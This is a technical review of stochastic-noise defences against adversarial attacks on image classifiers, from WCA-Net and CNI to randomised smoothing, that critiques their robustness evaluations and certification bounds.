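(The table does at least show that Learn2Perturb's noise has a substantial effect on its scores. Noise that had shrunk to nothing would have left the network at 0%, like plain adversarial training.)

Accuracy is the wrong measure for this attack. Plain adversarial training scores 0.0% at every κ, the same as a network with no defence, although it is clearly more robust. The difference would be in how much the attack had to change the images, which the comparison leaves out. Rakin and colleagues reported the average distance for PNI, but only at κ = 0, where the altered images are least likely to keep fooling the network when the noise is drawn again. A more informative test would raise κ until accuracy on new draws reached zero, and then compare the distances.

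Raising κ makes the changes larger, but not necessarily visible. *DNNShield* (2022) gives an example in which a much more confident misclassification needed a larger change that was still imperceptible. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* shows how an attacker can look for a suitable margin. One defence it examines rejected images if their classification changed too easily under noise, or if they were too far from the decision boundary. The attack used 100 PGD steps to make a high-confidence adversarial example, then moved it back towards the boundary and stopped where it still withstood the noise.

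Jeddi and colleagues also report that Learn2Perturb passes all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks for gradient masking. Their own C&W results contradict this. The attack had no limit on the perturbation but still failed on most images, which is the third warning sign. It may have failed because of its small margin rather than misleading gradients, but the failure still counts because the checklist is meant to catch attacks that aren't working.

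The same lucky draws may have distorted a black-box test in which the attacker could change only one, two or three pixels. Jeddi and colleagues used an evolutionary search that started with 400 candidate changes and improved them over up to 75 rounds. If the search scores each candidate on one draw of the noise, it tends to keep candidates that did well only because of that draw. With three pixels changed, Learn2Perturb on ResNet-18 kept 53.9% accuracy, behind Adv-BNN's 59.7% but well ahead of plain adversarial training's 24.0%. Testing each surviving candidate on several new draws would have shown how much of that lead came from lucky draws.

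## WCA-Net and learned correlated noise

Unlike PNI, Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb, WCA-Net trains only on clean images, which is much faster, and learns noise that is correlated across features. Eustratiadis and colleagues presented it in 2021 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They reported 71.4% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, about 15 points above Learn2Perturb. Two earlier designs had each tried half of WCA-Net's approach.

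### A reward for noise, and correlated noise on the weights

Yu, Yang and colleagues, in *Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks*, showed that a noisy network could do without attacked images. One layer of their design, SE-SNN, computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each feature and draws the feature from that Gaussian. The loss rewards large standard deviations:

$$L = L_C + \frac{\omega}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\; b-\ln\sigma_{ij}\big)$$

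Here L_C is the usual classification loss, N is the number of images, K is the number of features and ω sets the strength of the reward. The entropy of a Gaussian grows with ln σ, and the reward stops once ln σ reaches b. For adversarial defence, Yu and colleagues set b to 16, which corresponds to a σ of about 9 million, so in practice the reward never stops.

Training can increase this reward without making the classifier any noisier. In a network with ReLUs, doubling every μ and σ and halving the weights of the next layer leaves the outputs unchanged but raises every ln σ by 0.69.

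SE-SNN's noise depends on the input, because the layer computes σ from the image. Yu and colleagues tested it as a defence only on MNIST, against FGSM and C&W. They averaged the attacker's gradients over several noise draws but didn't run PGD. SE-SNN did best, and its lead under FGSM was largest at high perturbation limits, which went up to 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker at that limit can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat chance against a perfect attack. A clear lead at 0.5 would therefore mean that the attack was failing.

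Correlated noise came from Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*. Their design, CNI, keeps PNI's adversarial training but gives the noise a covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = \Lambda + VV^{\top}$$

The diagonal matrix Λ holds the independent part of the noise. V has one row per weight and, in most of the experiments, five columns. The program draws five random numbers shared by all the weights, and V sets how much each one contributes to the noise on each weight. This keeps the number of entries manageable. The largest layers of a ResNet-20 have 36,864 weights each, so a full covariance matrix for one layer would have about 680 million free entries, while V has 184,320.

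On ResNet-20, CNI reached 48.8% under PGD-7, compared with 46.1% for a PNI network that Zheltonozhskii and colleagues trained themselves. Clean accuracy was 78.5%, down from PNI's 82.8%. As the attack took more steps, CNI's accuracy fell to about 33% and levelled off there. They took this as confirmation that the robustness was real, but a plateau is weak evidence, as PNI's long PGD runs showed. A fall of about 16 points is also large. (Plain adversarial training had 39.1% under seven steps. They plot no curve for it, so it's unclear which network would be ahead after 100.)

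CNI's lead also disappeared on adversarial images that Zheltonozhskii and colleagues transferred from a second CNI network. Accuracy was 58.8% with plain adversarial training, 54.6% with PNI and 54.1% with CNI. The attack was probably stronger against CNI because the source network had the same design, but PNI also trailed plain adversarial training by 4.2 points.

On a wider network, the noise grew instead of shrinking, and training became so slow that it required a penalty on V. Adversarial training can evidently either increase or decrease the noise scale.

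### The theorem behind WCA-Net

WCA-Net adds its noise z to the features f(x) just before the final linear layer. With two classes and a single logit, the network is

$$h(x) = w^{\top}\big(f(x)+z\big)+b, \qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = LL^{\top}$$

where w holds the final layer's weights, b is now that layer's bias and L is a lower triangular matrix that training fits. The logit is then Gaussian as well, with variance wᵀΣw. Eustratiadis and colleagues use this to limit how much damage an attack can do:

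1. Let m be the margin without noise and τ the standard deviation of the noise in the logit, so that τ² = wᵀΣw. The network gets the image wrong with probability Φ(−m/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
2. Suppose that no perturbation within the limit can change the noise-free logit by more than Δ. Under attack, the chance of an error is at most Φ((Δ − m)/τ).
3. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), so the gap G between the attacked and the clean error probability satisfies

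$$G \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\, w^{\top}\Sigma w}}$$

More noise in the logit makes the bound smaller. WCA-Net therefore adds a reward for it, with one term for each class i:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_C \;-\; \sum_i \ln\big(w_i^{\top}\Sigma w_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\|w\|^2$$

The name stands for weight-covariance alignment, because the reward is largest when the noise points in the same directions as the weights.

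This reward is strong enough to reverse the result of the earlier example with one logit and a margin of 2, where ordinary training shrank the noise to zero. Adding −ln τ² to the loss while keeping the margin fixed at 2 makes the noise grow to a standard deviation of about 5.6, at which the network gets 36% of draws wrong. Training then has to raise the margin to restore accuracy.

The reward can also rise with no effect on robustness. Multiplying w by 10 multiplies the margin, τ and Δ by 10, so the error rates and the bound stay the same, but the reward rises by 4.6. Eustratiadis and colleagues recognised this risk and added the penalty λ, which they also apply to the covariance. They describe WCA-Net as free of hyperparameters (settings that the designer chooses), but they chose λ, which limits the noise, by a grid search. At their setting of 0.0001, a single noise scale with a single class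 would grow to 1/√λ, or 100, if the classification loss played no part.

### Correlated noise in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two features with weights w = (1, 1) and a clean margin of 2, and an attack can lower the margin by 3. Without noise, the network classifies the input correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Now suppose each feature has noise with variance 1, and the correlation between the two noise terms can vary.

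| Noise | wᵀΣw | Clean error | Attacked error | Gap (points) | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.0 | 8% | 76% | 68 | 85 |
| Correlation +0.8 | 3.6 | 15% | 70% | 55 | 63 |
| Correlation −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1% | 94% | 94 | above 100 |
| Correlation +0.8, ten times the size | 360 | 46% | 52% | 6 | 6 |

With positive correlation, the noise on the two features adds up in the logit instead of partly cancelling, so the same amount of noise per feature gives a smaller gap. Uncorrelated noise can match this only if the weights lie along an axis. For example, weights of (√2, 0) with all the noise on the first feature give wᵀΣw = 4, the maximum for noise with this total variance. Eustratiadis and colleagues argue that correlated noise gives this benefit without restricting the direction of the weights.

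The theorem's main weakness is that it limits the difference between two error rates but doesn't limit how high either one is. In the last row, the gap is only 6 points, but the network is close to guessing on both clean and attacked images. In the second row, noise lowers the attacked error from 100% to 70% because it sometimes undoes the attack by chance. If the attack could lower the margin by only 1, the network without noise would never be wrong, and the same correlated noise would make it wrong on 30% of draws.

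A network can combine a small bound with high clean accuracy only if it doesn't need the noise. Eustratiadis and colleagues report 93.2% accuracy on clean images and 71.4% under PGD, a drop of 21.8 points. If a single image had those probabilities of being classified correctly, τ would have to be at least 1.83Δ for the bound to guarantee a drop no larger than that. The clean probability of 93.2% would require a margin of about 1.49τ, which is at least 2.7Δ. An attack that can shift the margin by at most Δ couldn't change that image's classification even with the noise off.

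They also didn't compute Δ for their deep networks. They checked the bound on linear classifiers that separate the digits zero and one in MNIST, where Δ is the perturbation limit times the sum of the absolute weights. PGD never violated the bound there, and the classifier with correlated noise was more robust than the one with uncorrelated noise. These results support the algebra, but they don't show whether the bound is useful for a ResNet-18.

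Another problem arises when the classes have separate weights. The theorem covers two classes with one logit, whereas the loss rewards noise in each class's score, even though a prediction depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose two classes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and all the noise falls on the first feature, with variance 9. Both terms wᵢᵀΣwᵢ equal 9, so the reward is large. But the noise always moves the two scores by the same amount, so the prediction isn't random.

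### The reported results

The main experiments use a ResNet-18 with an added layer that reduces the features to 32. PGD takes ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, and averages 50 draws of the noise per step. Accuracy stopped falling at about 40 draws, so 50 were enough. Ten steps leave less margin, because the attack starts from the original image and a colour value reaches the limit only if every step goes the same way. One wrong step leaves it at 80% of the limit.

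An earlier version of the paper calls the design A²SNN and combines the alignment reward with an entropy reward like SE-SNN's. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.4%, but it scored almost the same under PGD. Some of the control experiments came out very differently in the two versions:

| Accuracy under PGD, CIFAR-10 | Earlier version | ICML version |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 72.0% | 71.4% |
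| Alignment reward with uncorrelated noise | 18.0% | 55.9% |
| Noise trained afterwards, on a frozen network | 70.3% | 41.6% |
| Ten draws averaged for each prediction | 68.6% | 68.8% |

The score for a frozen network fell by almost 29 points between the earlier version and the ICML version, and Eustratiadis and colleagues read both results as support for their theory. They took the high score in the earlier version as evidence that the benefit came from the effect in the theorem and not from better features. In the ICML version, they concluded from the low score that weights and noise need to adapt to each other. Both results could be right because the designs differ, but they can't both be evidence for the same explanation.

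The 15.5-point advantage of correlated over uncorrelated noise in the ICML version is also hard to attribute to the correlation. Any covariance matrix becomes diagonal under a suitable rotation of the axes. So if the added layer is linear, with no activation function after it, rotating the features and final weights of a network with uncorrelated noise can reproduce WCA-Net's behaviour exactly, with the same reward and penalty. The advantage would then have to come from how training reached its solution. *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) returned to uncorrelated noise on the features, maximised its variance, and reported a significant improvement over existing methods.

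### What noise before the last layer can do at most

A simple limit applies to any network with this kind of noise. Suppose that an attack succeeds with the noise off, so some wrong class scores at least as high as the true one. The noise adds a Gaussian with mean zero to the difference between those two scores. The true class can therefore win on at most half of the draws. If a share r of images survives attack with the noise off, robust accuracy with the noise on satisfies

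$$\mathrm{RA} \;\le\; r + \frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

For the 71.4% accuracy to be genuine, WCA-Net would have to classify at least 42.8% of images correctly under attack with the noise off. That is close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' network achieved under PGD-20 after full adversarial training, but WCA-Net trains only on clean images. Running PGD with the noise off would test this directly.

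The frozen network in the earlier version fails the test. Eustratiadis and colleagues trained it without noise, froze it, and then fitted only the noise. Their undefended network kept 0.8% accuracy under PGD. If the frozen network was as fragile as that one, its accuracy with noise could be at most 50.4%, but they reported 70.3%. In that case, the attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least about 20% of the images, even with 50 noise draws per step. The 41.6% reported in the ICML version is within the limit.

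Adversarial training gave another odd result in the earlier version. Training A²SNN on PGD images should have improved its resistance to PGD, but accuracy fell from 72.0% to 31.7%. Eustratiadis and colleagues concluded that their design doesn't need adversarial training. But the attack may have worked properly on the adversarially trained network and failed on the one trained without PGD images.

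Averaging ten draws reduces the noise in the prediction by a factor of about three, but accuracy falls by only 2.6 points. Lucky draws at prediction time therefore explain little of the 71.4% accuracy. Most of the images that PGD produced would also fail to fool a nearly noise-free network. In those cases, either the original image has no adversarial example within the limit or PGD didn't find one.

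### A black-box attack that beats PGD

The ICML paper's own table of attack results suggests that PGD missed stronger attacks on WCA-Net. At 8/255, white-box PGD, which has full access to the network, leaves it with 71.2% accuracy, while the black-box Square attack, which uses only the network's scores, leaves it with 49.0%. Square is also stronger at all the other limits in the table up to 32/255. A black-box attack beating a white-box one is the second of the five warning signs.

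The true robust accuracy is probably below 49.0%, because noise interferes with Square too. The noise makes the scores random, so Square will sometimes keep a useless change or discard a good one. An accuracy of 49.0% also no longer implies that the network has any robustness with the noise off, since the limit for r = 0 is 50%.

Eustratiadis and colleagues went through the five signs and concluded that WCA-Net showed none. For the comparison with black-box attacks, they used attacks that change one, two, three or five pixels, and found FGSM and PGD stronger. But a pixel attack may change a few pixels by any amount, while PGD may change every pixel slightly, so neither result says much about the other. Square works under the same limit as PGD, and the checklist leaves it out. (The pixel attack had problems of its own. With the 75 rounds that Jeddi and colleagues had used, it became weaker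 as it was allowed more pixels, so Eustratiadis and colleagues increased the limit to 1,000 rounds.)

The random-sampling check in the WCA-Net paper couldn't have found a problem, because it used only images on which FGSM had already succeeded. The paper reports 98% accuracy on 1,000 random perturbations of each of 100 such images. A useful check would have started from images that FGSM and PGD had failed to break.

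A larger network, a Wide ResNet with 46 million parameters, also gave suspicious results. Its accuracy was 97% on clean images. Under PGD, it was 80% at limits of 1/255 and 2/255, 77% at 4/255, 73% at 8/255, 70% at 16/255 and 34% at 32/255. The smallest limit lowered accuracy by 17 points, but a limit 16 times larger lowered it by only 10 more. This is close to the fifth warning sign, in which a larger limit doesn't help the attack.

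Random gradients are probably not the main cause, since averaging gradients over 50 draws lowered the earlier version's accuracy by only 4.5 points. Noise on the logit changes only the gradient's length from draw to draw when there are two classes, but with ten it can also change which wrong class the gradient points towards.

The size of the scores is a more likely cause. The reward favours large noise in the scores, and the classification loss then favours even larger margins. Once the true class leads by about 100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other classes' probabilities to zero and the gradient disappears. Feng and colleagues found a similar numerical failure in the Bayesian networks. This explanation is only a guess for WCA-Net, but measuring the network's scores would quickly confirm it or rule it out. Eustratiadis et al., who also proposed WCA-Net, later attributed this family's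 robustness partly to gradient obfuscation.

### Taking the covariance from the network's own activations

A more recent design, from Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues' *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), uses a measured covariance instead of a learned one. The brain's responses to the same stimulus vary from one occasion to the next, and the researchers wanted to know whether the structure of this noise could make a network more robust.

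They first train a small network with three convolutional layers on clean images from Fashion-MNIST. They attack the training images and record how each attack changes the activations at a chosen layer. They use the covariance of those changes as the covariance of the noise, so the noise is strongest in the directions in which attacks move the activations. Finally, they freeze the layers up to that point and retrain the later ones on clean images with the noise switched on.

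Their method uses noise in almost the opposite way to WCA-Net, whose training favours weights that pick up the noise. In their method the noise is fixed and retraining minimises only the classification loss, which favours weights that don't pick it up. In the two-feature example, suppose that attacks move both features together, so the noise does too. Weights of (1, 1) pick up all of the noise, and weights of (1, −1) pick up none. If (1, −1) can still separate the classes, retraining will move the weights towards it, and the attack's shift will then cancel out as well. This could produce real robustness that would remain with the noise switched off.

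Preble and colleagues compared their noise with uncorrelated noise whose strength varied by feature and with noise of equal strength everywhere. They scaled all three to the same average variance. With noise at the second layer, a variance of 2 and a perturbation limit of 0.16, mean accuracy over ten runs was:

| Attack | Correlated | Uncorrelated, varying | Uncorrelated, equal | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
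| FGSM | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Square | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

(AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The paper's text gives 55% for correlated noise under AutoPGD at 0.166, but elsewhere gives that figure for a limit of 0.10, so 0.166 looks like a slip.)

The attacks rank in the expected order, with AutoPGD strongest and both versions of PGD far ahead of Square, so the clearest warning sign from WCA-Net is absent here. The 95% confidence intervals for correlated noise are only 1 to 3 points wide, so its lead over the other kinds under the gradient attacks is unlikely to be due to chance. But Preble and colleagues don't describe averaging over draws, and noise this strong could easily mislead an attack that uses one draw per step. Correlated noise has most of its variance where attacks move the activations,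 so it might mislead them more than uncorrelated noise of the same total size. Under Square, which uses no gradients, correlated noise leads the varying kind by only 4 points.

The benefit of correlation also depends on the layer. With noise at the first layer and AutoPGD at 0.10, uncorrelated noise of varying strength did best, with 56% accuracy against 49% for correlated noise. At the second layer, correlated noise did better, with 54% against 37%.

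Preble and colleagues also measured the covariance on images with ordinary Gaussian noise instead of attacks. Under AutoPGD at 0.18, the network using this covariance kept 33% accuracy, compared with 25% for the one whose covariance came from AutoPGD. At 0.04, the figures were 69% and 72%. The directions that matter may therefore be ones in which the network is sensitive to almost any fine-grained change.

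They also tested the method on a small vision transformer with CIFAR-10, where correlated noise again beat uncorrelated noise at the best noise strength for each limit, over four runs. They present the work as a proof of concept. Standard adversarial training did better on Fashion-MNIST, keeping 74% accuracy under PGD at 0.10, compared with 57% for correlated noise.

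## Noise learned at the input or the first layer

Noise on the image acts in the same space as the attack, so its effect is easier to analyse than that of noise on weights or hidden activations. Three designs train a network with noise at or near the input, and all three remove the randomness before the network classifies anything. Their robustness scores therefore can't come from lucky noise draws or from gradients distorted by random noise, although a weak attack can still inflate them. Randomised smoothing instead keeps the noise on and takes a vote over thousands of draws, which makes it possible to prove that no attack within a certain distance will succeed.

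### A generator that searches for harmful noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, wanted to protect networks against common corruptions such as snow, blur and sensor noise, which nobody designs to fool a classifier. Their method, Adversarial Noise Training (ANT), trains two networks against each other. A small generator with parameters φ turns standard Gaussian numbers into noise δ, and the classifier f learns to withstand that noise:

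$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big], \qquad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon$$

Clipping keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. The generator doesn't take the image as input, so its noise doesn't depend on the image. Each of its filters covers a single pixel, so it can shape the distribution of the noise at each pixel but can't correlate the noise between pixels.

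The noise can't shrink here, because the generator is trained to raise the classifier's loss and the constraint fixes the size of the noise. For ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues set ε to 135, about the length of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 after clipping. Half of each training batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator and 20% has noise from earlier ones. Three times per epoch, Rusak and colleagues replace the generator with a new one trained from scratch, to keep the classifier from learning to resist only one noise distribution.

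The main benchmark is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Three of the 15 are kinds of noise, so the last column leaves them out. All the networks are ResNet-50s.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
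| ANT | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| ANT without earlier generators | 75.7% | 48.9% | 46.5% |

Plain Gaussian noise at a well-chosen level provides 10.2 of the 11.9 points that ANT gains over ordinary training. Learning the distribution adds the other 1.7 points, or 0.6 on corruptions other than noise. Without the earlier generators, learned noise does slightly worse than Gaussian noise. Hand-set noise also gave most of the benefit in Learn2Perturb and CTRW.

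Robustness to this noise is a much weaker property than robustness to an attack. The generator must find one distribution that works on average over all images, while an attacker can choose a separate perturbation for each image. For any fixed classifier and noise size,

$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}[L]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2=\epsilon} L\Big]$$

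ANT lowers the left-hand side, but this puts no upper limit on the right-hand side. In practice, an attack that moved images by an L2 distance of 0.12 reduced the ANT network's accuracy to 50.1%. Newly trained noise generators needed a median distance of about 95, some 800 times as far, to cause a misclassification.

Rusak and colleagues also ran PGD for 200 steps with an L∞ limit of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255. Accuracy under this attack was 18.1% with ordinary training, 28.1% with Gaussian noise, 28.6% with ANT and 58.5% with adversarial training. They ran the test only to check that ANT had not made the network easier to attack, and it supports no larger claim. Adversarial training, in turn, lowered accuracy on corrupted images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, 10 points below the ordinary one, and 5.8% in fog, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary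 one.

### Noise templates learned with the classifier

Panda and Roy (2018), in *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training improves Adversarial Robustness*, made claims about attacks directly. They multiply each training image by a template N, an array with one number for every colour value. There are 64 templates, one for each place in a batch of 64 images, and every batch uses the same set. The entries start at random between 0.8 and 1, and training then updates them along with the weights:

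$$\tilde x_j = x_j N_j, \qquad N_j \leftarrow N_j-\eta_N\frac{\partial L}{\partial N_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial N_j}=x_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde x_j}$$

The learning rate η_N is one or two orders of magnitude smaller than the one for the weights. Panda and Roy found that clean accuracy was highest when they applied only the negative gradients, so the template's entries could only increase. Adding the template instead of multiplying by it lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points.

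On MNIST, the templates came to resemble a bright blob in the middle of the image, where the digits are. Panda and Roy took this as a sign that the noise had learned about the distribution of the data. A simpler explanation is that, by the chain rule, a template entry gets zero gradient when its pixel is black (x = 0), so only entries in the middle, where some digits have ink, move from their starting values.

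At test time, the program averages the 64 templates into one and multiplies every image by it. The classifier is then an ordinary network with one extra fixed layer and no randomness. The white-box attacks used that layer's values as well as the network's weights. Panda and Roy tried FGSM, FGSM after a small random step, two-step FGSM, and PGD with 7 and 20 steps, both directly and as transfer attacks.

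Without adversarial training, a ResNet-18 with templates had 8.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box PGD-7 at 8/255, and less than 5% under PGD-20. Combining the templates with PGD adversarial training looked better:

| White-box attack | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with templates | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, limit 8/255 | 58.4% | 63.0% | 4.6 |
| PGD-20, limit 8/255 | 57.3% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
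| PGD-7, limit 16/255 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 11.0 |
| PGD-20, limit 16/255 | 42.8% | 45.0% | 2.2 |
| PGD-7, limit 32/255 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 15.0 |
| PGD-20, limit 32/255 | 28.0% | 30.1% | 2.1 |

The large gains come from an attack with too few steps to reach the two larger limits. Each step changes a colour value by 2/255, so seven steps change it by at most 14/255. With 20 steps, the gain is about 2 points at every limit. Even 20 steps can change a value by only 40/255, which leaves little room for steps in the wrong direction at the largest limit, and Panda and Roy didn't try more on CIFAR-10.

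The templates did best against transfer attacks. On adversarial images generated from an ordinary network's gradients, the lowest accuracy across the three FGSM variants at 8/255 was 81% with templates and 50.3% without. But white-box PGD-20 reduces the accuracy of the network with templates to less than 5%, so the 81% mainly reflects how poorly the attacks transfer between the two networks. Panda and Roy concede that the templates alone are not a strong defence.

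### Carrying the noise through the layers by formula

In *May the Noise be with you*, Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023) add Gaussian noise to the output of the first convolution, before its ReLU. They calculate the noise's effect on the class scores instead of drawing samples. Gaussian noise stays Gaussian after a linear layer, so the calculation is exact until the first ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

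There they use a Laplace approximation, which replaces a distribution with a Gaussian centred on its peak. For a value with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the rule is:

- The new mean is μ if μ is positive, and zero otherwise.
- The variance stays at σ² if μ is above −3σ, and drops to almost zero otherwise.

The rule is accurate for units that are clearly on. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, it gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 after the ReLU, and the true values are 2.01 and 0.96. It is inaccurate for units that are usually off. With μ = −1 and the same σ, it still gives a variance of 1, but the true variance is 0.07.

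The class scores then have approximate means μᵢ and variances σᵢ². With n classes, targets tᵢ and true class k, the loss is

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i}(t_i-\mu_i)^2\;-\;\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\ne k}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_k-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_k^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The first part pulls the mean scores towards their targets. The second rewards a high probability that the true class beats each rival. (The printed version swaps the two means in the final formula, evidently by mistake.)

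Under this rule, the means pass through the ReLUs as activations do in a network without noise. The method is therefore equivalent to training the noise-free network on a different loss, in which the noise determines how large a lead the true class needs. The program then classifies images with the noise off.

Arous and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under PGD. They report robustness only in plots, which show that more training noise increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy. They claim robustness similar to adversarial training, but the plots compare their networks with an undefended one.

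The formula is more useful for attacking a network that keeps its noise on. The closed-form loss approximates the average that EOT estimates from many draws, so a single pass gives a gradient that FGSM can use. The attacker has to know σ, which the white-box threat model allows. Arous and colleagues ran this one-step attack on an MNIST network with first-layer noise at σ = 0.6 and σ = 0.8. At 0.6, the network was almost as vulnerable as one with no defence, though they plot this result without giving accuracies.

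The means are the noise-free scores, so this attack follows the gradient of the noise-free network, and the noise affects only the weight given to each rival class. It is close to the noise-off attack that Rakin and colleagues left out of their evaluation of PNI.

In a side experiment on MNIST, Arous and colleagues trained the noise level σ, which fell from 1.9 to 0.7. They concluded that trained noise need not vanish. Their loss isn't convex in the noise, so the earlier proof that noise shrinks doesn't apply. But for a correctly classified image, less noise always lowers the loss, and the gradient with respect to σ shrinks once the noise is small compared with the correct class's lead over the others. The noise may have stopped falling at 0.7 because the gradient was almost zero.

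They also tried subtracting 0.25σ² from the loss to reward noise, and σ ended at 0.79. This is hard to reconcile with the formula. If the noise in the scores is proportional to σ, the probability term can push σ down with a slope of at most 0.24/σ, which is 0.13 at the starting value of 1.9. The reward pushes σ up with a slope of 0.95 at that value, so gradient descent should have increased σ.

### A proved radius from known noise

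Randomised smoothing uses the same ingredient, Gaussian noise of known size, but adds it to the image itself and keeps it on. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) established the standard form of the method. The smoothed classifier outputs whichever class the underlying network f chooses most often when the image carries random noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big]$$

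Let p(x) be the probability of the winning class. Moving the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but if the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The probability of that class can then change only so fast, whatever the network:

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(p(x+\delta)\big)\;\ge\;\Phi^{-1}\big(p(x)\big)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}$$

The class keeps its majority as long as the right-hand side is positive, so the vote is safe within an L2 radius of

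$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure, in which the program uses a first batch of draws to pick the class and a second batch to compute a lower confidence limit on that class's probability.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network answers "cat" on 9,900 of 10,000 draws in the second batch. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is at least 98.65%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9865) is 2.21, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.21 = 0.55. An attack of length 0.25 could at worst lower the probability of "cat" to 89%, and an attack would need a length of at least 0.55 to bring the vote to a tie.

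This is a lower bound on robustness, whereas an attack can give only an upper bound. It holds against EOT, attacks not yet invented, and an attacker who knows everything about the network. However, it covers only the majority vote, so a prediction from a single noise draw near the edge of the radius could still be wrong almost half the time.

The certified region is also smaller than the range of perturbations allowed in most tests of trained noise. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74. A certified L2 radius of 0.55 guarantees protection against all L∞ perturbations only up to about 2.5/255.

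RSE came close to having a certified guarantee of robustness. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the input. It also adds noise in later layers, but this doesn't rule out a guarantee, because the underlying classifier may itself be random, as Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) state in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*. If RSE counted votes instead of averaging probabilities, 50 draws that all agreed would certify a radius of 0.23.

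Larger radii need many more draws. Even if all 10,000 draws agree, the radius can't exceed 3.2σ. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) estimates that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 draws per image. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images with up to that many draws each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, which is nearly two minutes per image.

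### Why the noise level can't simply follow the image

Ordinary training would reduce σ, and the guarantee would shrink with it because R is proportional to σ. A single large σ isn't ideal either, because some images can still be classified correctly under heavy noise and others can't. Choosing σ separately for each image is the obvious improvement, but it invalidates the proof.

The inequality compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise. If the program chooses σ based on the image, the attacked image may get a different σ, and we can then infer very little about its vote from the vote at x. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.25 almost always has a length close to 13.86, with a spread of only 0.18. Noise with σ = 0.24 has a length close to 13.30, so the two noise distributions barely overlap.

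Suppose a network classifies any point more than 13.45 from the original image x as "cat" and any closer point as "dog". With σ = 0.25, it classifies 99% of noise draws at x as "cat", and the formula certifies a radius of 0.58. If the rule for choosing σ gives 0.25 at x but 0.24 at an image 0.1 away, the network classifies only about 20% of draws there as "cat", so the majority vote changes to "dog" well inside the certified radius.

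Real networks aren't built this way, but a proof that covers every network has to cover this one. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calculates that on CIFAR-10, at a probability of 99%, the ratio of the smaller σ to the larger must stay above 0.96, which leaves almost no room to adapt σ to the input.

The same paper describes an earlier remedy in which the program certifies a test image and then reserves a ball around it. Any later image inside that ball gets the same class. The guarantee holds, but the classifier's answers depend on the order in which images arrive. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that a scheme without this dependence did not notably improve on a single noise level.

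Hong and colleagues vary the noise across pixels instead. If pixel j has noise scale σⱼ, the guarantee covers any perturbation whose length is at most R after each pixel's change is divided by its σⱼ. They use neural networks to help choose the scales, and report improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii. But the ordinary L2 radius depends on the smallest scale, so training can reduce it by shrinking the noise at a single pixel. Scales that depend on the image also raise the problem that the noise can differ between x and x + δ.

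### What a learned noise level gains

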